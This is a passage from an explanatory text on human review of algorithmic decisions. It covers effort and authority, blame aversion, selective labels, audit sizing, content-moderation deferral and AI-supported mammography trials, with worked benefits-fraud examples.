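A more reliable machine can also lower the company's payoff. If the machine has authority, raising its success rate from 10% to 30% reduces the payoff from 0.68 to 0.65. The improvement would add 0.07 if the manager kept working as hard, but the manager works less. The manager's chance of success drops from 72% to 56%, which reduces the payoff by 0.10. Athey and colleagues therefore conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable machine even when a better one is available.

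The argument depends on the manager disliking the machine's choice. If the manager were equally happy with either candidate, effort would be 32% whoever had authority, and the company should give authority to the machine. Miller (2020) describes Athey's example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An unbiased system might motivate them to read every application so that they can argue against its choices, but they would lose that motive if the system could overrule them. A benefits caseworker who doesn't mind which claims the agency pays has no such motive, so under the model there is little reason to give that caseworker authority.

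### Do people work less with a better machine?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who is always right after investigating an applicant, but investigating takes effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth ten times as much to the recruiter as avoiding that effort. If the machine is right for 85% of applicants, the recruiter investigates them all and makes no mistakes. If it is right for 92%, the recruiter accepts all its answers, and accuracy falls to 92%.

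To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so the right answers were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to 20 dollars for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter one of three machines or none, and told those with a machine how accurate it was. The table covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, and only their last 32 applications, which followed a practice period. The figures are adjusted for recruiters' characteristics.

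| Machine's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The experiment provides only weak evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions, although it is often cited as showing this. The difference of one percentage point between recruiters using the 75% and 85% machines could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account, the weaker machine's users did better by 0.2 points, with p between 0.05 and 0.06. The evidence that they spent more time is much clearer, although they did not open significantly more sections of each application. Recruiters with the 85% machine spent about as long as those with no machine, so the weaker machine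 made recruiters take more care, rather than the better one making them noticeably lazier.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the 85% machine alone would have been about ten percentage points more accurate than its users. Removing the recruiters would have improved accuracy far more than keeping them alert. Collins also notes that the instructions described one machine as performing "very well" and the other as performing just "well", so the stated accuracy may not have caused the difference. He doubts that the result would replicate.

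Later evidence is also mixed. The fact-checkers in the study by Agarwal and others spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident, but this made their own judgement only slightly worse. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied tennis officials before and after players could challenge their calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that locates the ball to within a few millimetres. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, the error rate of officials' initial calls was 1.1 percentage points lower once players could challenge them. That difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that officials relaxed because the system would correct them. They may have stayed careful because the whole stadium saw their mistakes, so the result may not apply to caseworkers, whose mistakes may never be discovered.

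Total output can rise even when workers put less effort into each case. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who spends less of it on each project as the machine improves, and finishes more projects. Output rises as long as the worker judges the machine correctly, but can fall if the worker overrates it. Athey and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result, partly because the employee in their model has no other useful work to do. An agency should therefore find out whether caseworkers use the time they save to review more claims.

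Paying reviewers for accuracy can restore their effort, but it becomes more expensive as the machine improves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a rational reviewer will accept the machine's answer unless checking raises the chance of being right by more than the cost of the effort divided by the value of a correct answer to the reviewer. Suppose that checking a claim catches every error but costs a caseworker 5 euros' worth of effort. If the machine is wrong on 10% of claims, the caseworker needs a bonus of at least 50 euros for each correct decision. If it is wrong on 1%, the bonus must be at least 500 euros, and the agency pays it even on claims that the machine got right by itself.

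*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. They find that an organisation may rationally choose a less reliable machine, or let the machine work alone and accept its failures. In the example, the agency could pay caseworkers only for confirmed errors they catch. At 500 euros per error, this would average 5 euros per claim, but the agency would have to verify every catch. It also helps if people can tell when the machine is likely to fail, because they then need to check only those cases.

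### A reviewer who knows more but wants something else

A caseworker may learn things in an interview that the machine cannot, but use them to pursue different goals from the agency's. Suppose the agency wants to stop claims only above a probability of 0.75, while a stricter caseworker stops them above 0.5. The caseworker will then stop claims between 0.5 and 0.75 that the agency wants to let through.

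A claim scored at 0.40 has an expected cost of 200 euros if it is paid without review. If the caseworker decides, the cost depends on how much they learn from the interview. This example assumes that one interview in three is suspicious and the other two are reassuring, and it leaves out the cost of review.

| What the interview reveals | Probability after a suspicious interview | Probability after a reassuring one | Expected cost if the caseworker decides |
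|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 200 euros |
| A little | 0.60 | 0.30 | 300 euros |
| A lot | 0.90 | 0.15 | 100 euros |

The agency is worse off when the caseworker learns a little from the interview than when the caseworker learns nothing, because after a suspicious interview the caseworker stops a claim that the agency would still want to pay. When the interview reveals a lot, the agency and the caseworker agree on what to do whether or not the interview is suspicious.

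Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves the general rule for private information that can take two values. Handing over the decision helps only if one value puts the probability below both the human's and the organisation's thresholds and the other puts it above both. The human must therefore act differently depending on the information, and each action must be the one the organisation would choose if it had the same information.

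When interviews reveal a lot compared with the size of the disagreement, the agency should therefore let the caseworker decide. It should settle the claim automatically when no likely finding would change its own decision. Between these cases, it can limit the caseworker's authority, for example by requiring documentary evidence before a caseworker stops a claim and then applying its own threshold to that evidence. Xu also describes a limit used by child protection services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where reports of maltreatment above certain risk scores go forward automatically and a social worker decides the rest. This would be sensible if social workers investigated too few cases because investigating takes effort.

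A rule that a human must decide every case removes these options. Xu proves that such a rule makes decisions worse at some scores whenever the two thresholds differ and the human's information is imperfect. An organisation under this rule may do better with a less informative machine if extra detail from a more informative one would push the human towards the wrong action.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. With a little information, the caseworker is wrong on 33% of these claims, compared with 40% if the agency pays them all, but the caseworker's mistakes cost more. A model with fixed error rates would still give the right answer if the agency measured the caseworker's miss and false-alarm rates on claims with this score, but not if it used the caseworker's average rates across all claims.

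Private information may also be less useful than people think. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Some of these judges may have been pursuing other goals, but most judges' overrides still did not improve the predictions. An institution with enough data could let only the better judges override the algorithm.

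### When overruling the machine is risky

Even a well-informed caseworker who shares the agency's goals may follow a bad recommendation to avoid blame. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add this to the loss function. The agency's costs stay the same, but the caseworker feels an extra cost, Δ, after any mistake that went against the recommendation. The caseworker then stops a claim when p is above

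- c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN + Δ), if the machine recommends stopping
- (c_FP + Δ) / (c_FP + c_FN + Δ), if it recommends paying.

If Δ is 1,000 euros, the threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.50 after a recommendation to stop and 0.83 after a recommendation to pay. Suppose the machine scores a claim at 0.80 and recommends stopping it, and a call to the employer lowers the probability to 0.60. The caseworker still stops the claim, at an expected cost to the agency of 600 euros, although the expected cost of paying it is 300. The call provided useful information, but fear of blame kept the caseworker from acting on it.

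This differs from anchoring because the caseworker's beliefs are correct. Teaching the caseworker about the machine's weaknesses would not help, but changing how the agency treats overrides might. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that doctors follow recommendations partly because a malpractice claim is easier to defend against if they did what was expected. The pressure to follow a recommendation is often stronger in one direction. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant against advice may face an outcry, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

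They show that a recommendation can be worse than none if Δ is large and the machine has little to add. One remedy is to reduce how often the machine gives the recommendation that people fear to overrule. Another is for the machine to give no recommendation when it is unsure. However, fear of blame can correct a bias. The strict caseworker who stops claims above 0.5 might treat both errors as costing 500 euros. With a Δ of 1,000 euros and a recommendation to pay, that caseworker's threshold would rise to the agency's 0.75.

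The best evidence that recommendations affect decisions apart from the information in them comes from Kentucky. Judges there already had risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. The recommendation also had a large effect on decisions about people with minor charges and no risk factors, for whom the score added almost nothing to what judges already knew. These results fit the idea that the recommendation protected judges from blame, but judges may also have taken it as a statement of what the state wanted.

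In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), judges seeking re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution seems to have done little for public safety.

Almog and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

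The tennis officials also changed which mistakes they made. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "out" call, the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start another argument, whereas reversing an "in" call usually settles the point. For balls landing within 20 mm of a line, the share of good balls wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 percentage points under review, and the share of bad balls wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 points.

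Almog and colleagues calculated how much this matters when deciding whether to buy the system. If both errors are equally costly and corrections are free, the new error rates justify spending about 32% more on the system than the old rates do. If an uncorrected "in" error costs more than about four times as much as an uncorrected "out" error, the old rates overstate the system's value. A benefits agency could see a similar shift, because claimants appeal when it wrongly stops their payments but not when it wrongly pays them. Caseworkers who dislike losing appeals would then approve more of the doubtful claims.

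### When fixed error rates are good enough

An agency can safely use fixed error rates if it measures them under the arrangement it plans to use, with the same authority, pay and recommendations. Rates measured when caseworkers saw only a score may no longer apply once the screen also shows a recommendation such as "stop".

The agency can also check how far the rates would have to change to alter its decision. Full human review of the 10,000 claims was too expensive even with perfect caseworkers, so no amount of effort would make it worthwhile. Two groups were worth reviewing. In the group where 76% of claims are invalid, review would remain worthwhile, before counting delay, until the caseworkers' error rate rose from 4% to about 44%. In the group where 30% are invalid, review stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 10%, so the agency most needs to know whether caseworkers are still checking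 claims in this group.

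## Missing outcomes and feedback loops

To find out whether caseworkers still catch invalid claims, the agency has to know which claims were invalid, but its own decisions often determine whether it learns this. If it pays a claim automatically, a caseworker may never look at it. Similarly, if a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Such data have selective labels, meaning that the institution knows the true outcome only for cases it decided or reviewed in a certain way.

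Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. The agency can have a caseworker check a paid claim for 30 euros, but the bank would have to lend money to someone it expects to default. A hospital that lets a machine clear a mammogram may wait years for a missed cancer to appear. Other gaps are permanent, as *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) shows for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right. The study replaces the missing outcomes with experts' judgements of what would otherwise have happened.

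### A miss rate based on reviewed claims

In the earlier example, the agency pays 9,255 of its 10,000 claims automatically, stops 50 and sends 695 to caseworkers. We assume for now that the caseworkers are right. They identify 391 invalid claims, 90 of which the machine alone would have paid, so the machine appears to miss 23% of invalid claims.

Now suppose fraudsters start using a forged payslip that the machine scores as safe. Of the 9,255 claims paid automatically, 278 are now invalid, up from 60. The caseworkers' records stay the same because caseworkers never see these claims. The machine's true miss rate is 51%, and the agency's average cost has risen from 7.84 to 18.74 euros per claim.

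Caseworkers could discover the problem through a random audit. If they checked 500 randomly chosen claims from the 9,255, they would find about 15 invalid ones, or 3%, which suggests about 278 invalid claims in total. About 12 of the 15 would contain the forged payslip. Suppose that 500 of the automatically paid claims have payslips with the same layout, and that 218 of these claims are invalid. Paying all 500 automatically costs an average of 218 euros per claim, and reviewing them costs 73 euros per claim, so sending them all to caseworkers would save about 72,700 euros.

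Reviewed cases can also make a machine look worse than it is. The machine's own answer would have been wrong on 26% of the 695 reviewed claims, compared with 2.5% of all 10,000 claims before the forgery. The agency chose the reviewed claims because the machine was likely to be wrong about them.

Caseworkers' own mistakes complicate the audit. If they wrongly flag 4% of valid claims and miss 4% of invalid ones, they will flag about 34 of the 500 audited claims instead of 15. They would have flagged 23 even before the forgery. A second caseworker could recheck the 34 for about 1,000 euros. If the agency knows the caseworkers' error rates, it can also correct the total with the formula

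true rate = (share flagged − f_H) / (1 − m_H − f_H),

which turns 6.8% flagged into 3% invalid. The agency should also go on paying audited claims until someone confirms a problem, because mistaken flags on valid claims would otherwise cost more than the audits themselves.

### How many audits it takes

The 3/q rule for deciding when to stop reviewing a group also gives the number of random audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one invalid claim, where q is the share of claims that are invalid. But finding one gives little idea of how many others there are. Estimating q to within half its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 15 × (1 − q)/q audits, roughly five times as many.

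| Share of claims that are invalid | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost at 30 euros each | Audits to estimate the share to within half its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 870 euros | 139 |
| 3% | 99 | 2,970 euros | 497 |
| 1% | 299 | 8,970 euros | 1,522 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 89,850 euros | 15,351 |

These figures assume that an audit always recognises an invalid claim. For very rare errors, random audits cost too much unless each error is extremely harmful. The agency can reduce the cost by auditing more heavily where it suspects errors, as long as it then weights each audited claim by its chance of selection. A claim that had a one in ten chance should count as ten claims, and one that had a one in 100 chance should count as 100. This correction works only if every claim has some chance of selection.

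### Using differences in leniency

Courts can't release defendants at random to see who commits a crime. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposed a method called contraction, which relies on differences in leniency between decision-makers.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each handle 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, 90 of whom later miss their court date. The strict judge releases 800, 70 of whom miss theirs. To compare an algorithm with the strict judge, a researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and uses the algorithm to pick the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 35 of those 100 missed their court date, detaining them would have left 800 released defendants and 55 missed dates. That is 15 fewer missed dates than under the strict judge, at the same release rate. The researcher knows all the outcomes needed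 for this comparison because the lenient judge released all 900 defendants.

The comparison works only if the two judges have similar defendants, which is plausible if the court assigns cases at random. The judges must also differ in leniency, and the most lenient one must have heard enough cases. The comparison can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than that judge does. It also doesn't quite test the algorithm alone, because the lenient judge has already detained 100 people whom the algorithm might have released. The 55 missed dates are the result for a policy in which the judge detains 100 people and the algorithm detains 100 more.

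Lakkaraju and others tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The method works even when judges know things that aren't in the data. Suppose judges release defendants whose families come to court, and this isn't in their files. Released defendants will then pose less risk than jailed ones with identical files. An algorithm trained on the released defendants will underestimate the risk of the jailed ones, but contraction compares only people whose outcomes are known.

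*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences in leniency between judges to study bail decisions in New York City. In their simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" in the New York data mainly means failing to appear in court. These figures require more assumptions than the comparison between judges, because the simulated algorithm chooses from all defendants, including those whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

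Kleinberg and others acknowledge that judges may have aims other than preventing the predicted outcome, such as avoiding violent crime or racial inequity. Ashesh Rambachan later studied New York judges and estimated that at least 20% make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### What can be learned without random assignment

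Many institutions don't assign cases at random, so they rely on stronger assumptions, often that past decisions depended only on recorded information. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) criticises existing methods for making this assumption, because unrecorded factors that affected both the decision and the outcome make predictions inaccurate and evaluations misleading.

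Without that assumption, the data may give only a range. Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 70 of them default. If it had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 7%, if all the refused applicants would have repaid, to 37%, if none would have. If the bank assumes that refused applicants are between one and three times as likely to default as approved ones, the range narrows to between 10% and 16%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges of this kind for algorithms compared with better-informed human decision-makers. It obtains exact answers only if the missing outcomes are unrelated to unrecorded information and every type of case has some chance of being observed.

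In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes work by Ben-Michael and others that improves on the shortcuts people use when outcomes are missing. The work includes an application to a real criminal justice setting.

An institution that only wants to compare two procedures can avoid much of the problem by assigning cases to them at random. Suppose a bank randomly divides 2,000 applicants between loan officers who see a machine's score and officers who don't. The officers without the score approve 600 applicants, of whom 540 repay. The officers with the score approve 620, of whom 570 repay. Each half contains about the same number of people who would repay, so the officers with the score must wrongly refuse about 30 fewer of them. They also make 10 fewer bad loans. The bank still doesn't know how many good applicants either group refused, but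 it can use these differences to choose a procedure.

### Cases on which experts agree

Differences in leniency can't help with cases that everyone decides the same way. If every judge jails a certain type of defendant, no judge's records show what such people do after release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova raise this objection in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). The usual statistical corrections assume that every type of case has some chance of a known outcome. They argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the cases people find easiest to refuse will never appear in the labelled data.

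One proposal is to use experts' agreement where outcomes are missing. If nearly all experts would make the same decision on a case, the system treats that decision as the right answer and trains on it. For other cases, it trains on observed outcomes. In the benefits example, if every caseworker would stop a claim from an employer that doesn't exist, the agency could record such claims as invalid without paying any of the claims to find out.

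The later paper *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops this idea for a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to investigate a report. In simulations with selective labels, a model trained to copy the workers' decisions was unaffected, because every decision is recorded. All the other methods did worse than they had with complete labels, especially one based on the learning-to-defer method of Madras and others. Combining expert agreement with observed outcomes worked best in every simulation except the one designed to show where that method fails.

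Experts can agree and still be wrong. In the experiment by Taib and others, readers working without the AI correctly cleared only 21% of the normal mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged. A machine trained on the readers' shared answers would have learned to repeat their mistakes. An institution should therefore check a sample of unanimous decisions another way, for example by contacting the employer.

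### Accepting or reviewing cases in order to learn

Sometimes an institution should accept a case that looks like a bad risk, because the outcome will improve later decisions. Suppose a bank earns 100 euros on a repaid loan and loses 500 on a default. It thinks a new type of customer is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 90% or 70%. At 90% it would earn 40 euros per loan on average, and at 70% it would lose 80. The next loan therefore has an expected loss of 20 euros, and a bank that looked only at that loan would refuse it.

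But if 1,000 such customers will apply, the bank could lend to the first 20 at an expected loss of 400 euros. If those loans are enough to tell which rate is correct, the bank has an even chance of earning about 39,000 euros on the other 980. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) shows that when applicants' individual features are ignored, the best policy is an acceptance threshold that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. The bank should be most lenient at the start, when it learns the most from each outcome.

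The same reasoning applies to human review. In the queue model of Saketos and colleagues, the system learns the right answer only for questions it defers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), the earlier version of Lykouris and Weng's paper on congested systems, shows that this limit can justify reviewing cases purely to learn from them. Its setting is a social media platform that receives far more posts than people can read. Facebook, for example, reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

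When a post arrives, the machine can observe only its type, such as text or video. It decides whether to keep or remove the post for now, and whether to send it to the review queue or let that decision stand. Whenever a reviewer is free, the machine chooses which waiting post to send next. The reviewer finds out how harmful the post is and reverses the machine's decision if it was wrong. Each post matters only for a limited lifetime, after which people stop viewing it.

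Suppose first that the platform already knows how harmful each type tends to be. Let r be the expected loss per period from the better of keeping and removing a post of a certain type, and ℓ the type's lifetime. An unreviewed post then costs r × ℓ on average. A reviewed post costs r for each period it waits, and it also delays other posts. The algorithm, called BACID, sends a post to review when

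β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting.

The factor β determines how errors are weighed against queueing. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. Reviewers take their next post from the type whose queue length times review speed is largest.

For example, suppose text posts are harmful half the time and matter for 10,000 periods, whereas videos are harmful 95% of the time and matter for 1,000. Leaving up a harmful post costs 1 per period, as does taking down a benign one. For text, r is 0.5, so the platform admits posts to review while 35 or fewer are waiting. For videos, r is 0.05 because removing them all is wrong 5% of the time, so the platform admits a video only when no other video is waiting.

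The usual practice is instead to send reviewers the posts whose average harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Types of post whose average harm is near the borderline may do little harm or good, while other types vary widely. Suppose one type has a harm of 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and another has a harm of 1 in 30% of cases and −1 in the rest. The first type's average is exactly on the borderline, but reviewing the second prevents six times as much loss. Fixed thresholds also do not depend on how many posts are waiting for review.

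Lykouris and Weng prove a bound on BACID's extra cost, compared with an idealised use of the same reviewers, that grows with the square root of the longest post lifetime. If posts matter for four times as long, the bound roughly doubles, whereas the extra cost can quadruple if people review no posts or every post. When posts arrive faster than people can read them, reviewing everything makes the queue keep growing, and most posts expire before anyone reaches them. In a simulation of 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two, BACID's extra cost stayed close to zero, while rules that ignored the queue did much worse.

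When a platform doesn't know how harmful each type of post is, it has a reason to review some posts only to learn. A standard approach, similar to the cautious estimates that Saketos and colleagues use, is to assume the largest loss consistent with the evidence so far. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail completely. If text posts fill the queue before any videos arrive, reviewers keep taking posts from the text queue because it stays longer, and with probability close to 1 they never review a video. The machine's estimate of the harm of videos stays at zero, so it leaves them all up, although 95% are harmful.

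Reviewing one video prevents less loss than reviewing one text post, so a rule that considers posts individually correctly puts text first. But reviewing a few videos would teach the machine to remove all later ones, a benefit the rule ignores. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue for learning. A post enters this queue if there isn't yet enough data to determine whether posts of its type are harmful on average, and reviewers take it before any other post. The queue holds only one post at a time, so learning can't use up all the reviewers' time.

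The number of these reviews provably grows only logarithmically with time when types are clearly harmful or clearly benign on average. For two types with average harms of 0.9 and −0.9, the bound is about 1,080 reviews over 100,000 periods. In a simulation of the text and video example, the standard approach reviewed no videos, whereas the new algorithm soon identified them as harmful. The benefit was greatest for videos with moderate lifetimes, because very short-lived videos did little harm and reviewers eventually reached long-lived ones under either method.

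A platform could instead reserve a fixed share of its reviewers for labelling, but Lykouris and Weng object that this wastes reviewers' time when the flow of posts changes. For platforms with many types of posts, they estimate harm from features that the types share and group posts that take similar amounts of time to review.

The model assumes that reviewers are perfect and that each type's harm distribution never changes. The second assumption is a serious weakness for fraud detection, because the algorithm stops sending a type to reviewers for learning once it has enough evidence that the type is harmless. If fraudsters later exploit that type, as with the forged payslips, the learning rule won't send it back to reviewers. An agency that faces changing fraud needs to keep auditing some cases at random indefinitely.

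### When decisions shape the next round of data

The errors from selective labels can grow when an institution retrains its machine on the results. Suppose 5% of claims are invalid in each of two cities, and an agency reviews 40% of claims in the first and 10% in the second. If it records every unchecked claim as valid, the recorded invalid rates will be 2% and 0.5%. A machine trained on these records will treat claims from the first city as four times as risky. If the agency then moves all its reviews there, it will find no invalid claims in the second city, which will seem to justify the move.

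*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves that a similar loop can arise when software allocates police patrols. Officers record the crimes they see, and those records lead the software to send them back to the same neighbourhoods. This can continue regardless of the true crime rates. Residents' crime reports provide some independent evidence, but Ensign and others found that they only weaken the loop.

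Their remedy changes only the data that go into the software. The agency can do something similar by dividing each city's recorded rate by the share of that city's claims it reviewed. Both 2% / 0.4 and 0.5% / 0.1 give 5%. This works only if reviewers chose claims at random within each city, and it can't recover a rate for a city with no reviews.

Machine advice can also influence the labels directly. Suppose caseworkers see a recommendation to pay and therefore miss 40% of the invalid claims that the machine would have paid. Of the 90 such claims in the 30% group, caseworkers record 36 as valid. Retraining on those records trains the machine to repeat its mistakes, and its measured miss rate falls. Caseworkers should therefore audit claims without seeing the machine's answer.

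Deferral changes the mix of cases that reviewers see, which may change how they judge. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images were positive, meaning they showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the positive ones.

The researchers then asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 90% of the images for one group, 50% for a second and 10% for a third. Participants correctly classified 62% of the smooth galaxies in the first group, 72% in the second and 79% in the third. This is the opposite of what earlier research on airport security and mammography had found, where people tended to miss whatever was rare.

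Pesenti and others suggest that participants expected a roughly even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, participants who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. But that analysis was exploratory, and the participants were amateurs who received no feedback and didn't know the mix, so experienced caseworkers may behave differently. The study is better evidence that the mix can affect accuracy than that it always affects it in this direction.

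The researchers suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven. An agency could also put random audits into the same queue as ordinary reviews, without marking them as audits. In the benefits example, 56% of reviewed claims are invalid before the forgery. Adding 150 random audits would lower that share to about 46% and show caseworkers what ordinary claims look like.

### What random audits are worth

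Auditing a claim the machine would pay almost never saves money on that claim. Audits are valuable because they can find a problem that affects many other claims. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a forgery like the one described above has begun, and that the agency recognises the pattern once its audits have found two examples. Extra review would then save 72,700 euros over the next 10,000 claims.

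| Random audits | Chance of finding two forgeries if they exist | Expected saving | Cost of audits | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 4,800 euros | 1,500 euros | 3,300 euros |
| 100 | 69% | 10,000 euros | 3,000 euros | 7,000 euros |
| 150 | 87% | 12,700 euros | 4,500 euros | 8,200 euros |
| 200 | 95% | 13,800 euros | 6,000 euros | 7,800 euros |
| 500 | almost 100% | 14,500 euros | 15,000 euros | −500 euros |

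About 150 audits give the best result here, adding roughly a fifth to the 695 ordinary reviews. The chance of a forgery is a guess, but even if it were one in ten, 100 audits would still bring a net gain of about 2,000 euros. More audits would be worthwhile if the agency kept using the discovery for several years.

The table also shows which work to drop when caseworkers are short of time. The first 100 audits are worth an average of 70 euros each after subtracting their cost. An ordinary review saves 297 euros in the 76% group and 72 euros in the 30% group, before counting delay. The agency should therefore review the 76% group first, then treat audits and reviews of the 30% group as about equally valuable. If it cuts audits first because they rarely find anything, it will save 30 euros per audit but lose its only evidence about the claims that nobody reviews.

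## Machines that clear normal breast-screening examinations

In the benefits example, the agency pays its 9,255 lowest-scored claims without a caseworker looking at them. The equivalent in breast screening is autonomous clearing, in which software declares an examination normal and no human reads it. Screening seems well suited to this because fewer than 1 in 100 examinations show cancer, and radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images. Several large trials support using AI to help read examinations, but in most of them a human still read every examination.

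### How screening programmes read mammograms

Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in Norway. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high probability of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either of them sends the examination to a consensus meeting. The meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If those tests find no cancer, the recall was a false positive.

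The detection rate is the number of cancers that screening finds per 1,000 women screened. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. The number of interval cancers is the closest measure a programme has of its false negatives, but many of these cancers were not visible at screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

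AI can be used in this process in three ways. The table assumes that the software gives 70% of examinations a low score, and it leaves out consensus meetings.

| Arrangement | Human readings of a low-score examination | Human readings of any other examination | Human readings per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 2 | 2 | 2,000 |
| AI decides between one and two readers | 1 | 2 | 1,300 |
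| AI replaces one reader | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Autonomous clearing | 0 | 2 | 600 |

Only autonomous clearing lets the machine make the final decision on a case. In the other two arrangements, a radiologist can still find a cancer that the software missed.

### Trials that kept a human reader

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of the AI group's examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That would mean about 1,100 readings per 1,000 women, 45% fewer than with double reading and close to the 44% reduction the trial measured.

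The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, include two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found by screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial mainly tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the data rule out a worsening larger than a margin fixed in advance. AuntMinnieEurope reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that AI-supported reading passed this test for interval cancers. News coverage put more weight on the 12% fall in interval cancers, but that fall could easily be due to chance, because the counts are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

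Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. The next screen would probably have found some of the other additional cancers, and some might never have harmed the woman. The trial's lead author, Kristina Lång, says researchers still need to study later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness.

MASAI is good evidence for reading low-risk examinations once instead of twice. It provides little evidence about leaving them unread, because a radiologist read every one, and any cancer the radiologist found in a low-risk examination counted as a success for the AI group. Jessie Gommers, the first author, says the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

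The German study PRAIM (2025) was larger but not randomised. Among 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and an examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them had used the AI. The women in the two groups, or the radiologists who read their mammograms, may therefore have differed in other ways that affect detection.

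Researchers have mostly used simulations to study replacing one human reader with software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from the British programme. In a simulation, using the software as the second reader raised detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. The saving was probably below 50% because another person had to review the cases where the software and the first reader disagreed.

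### The AITIC trial

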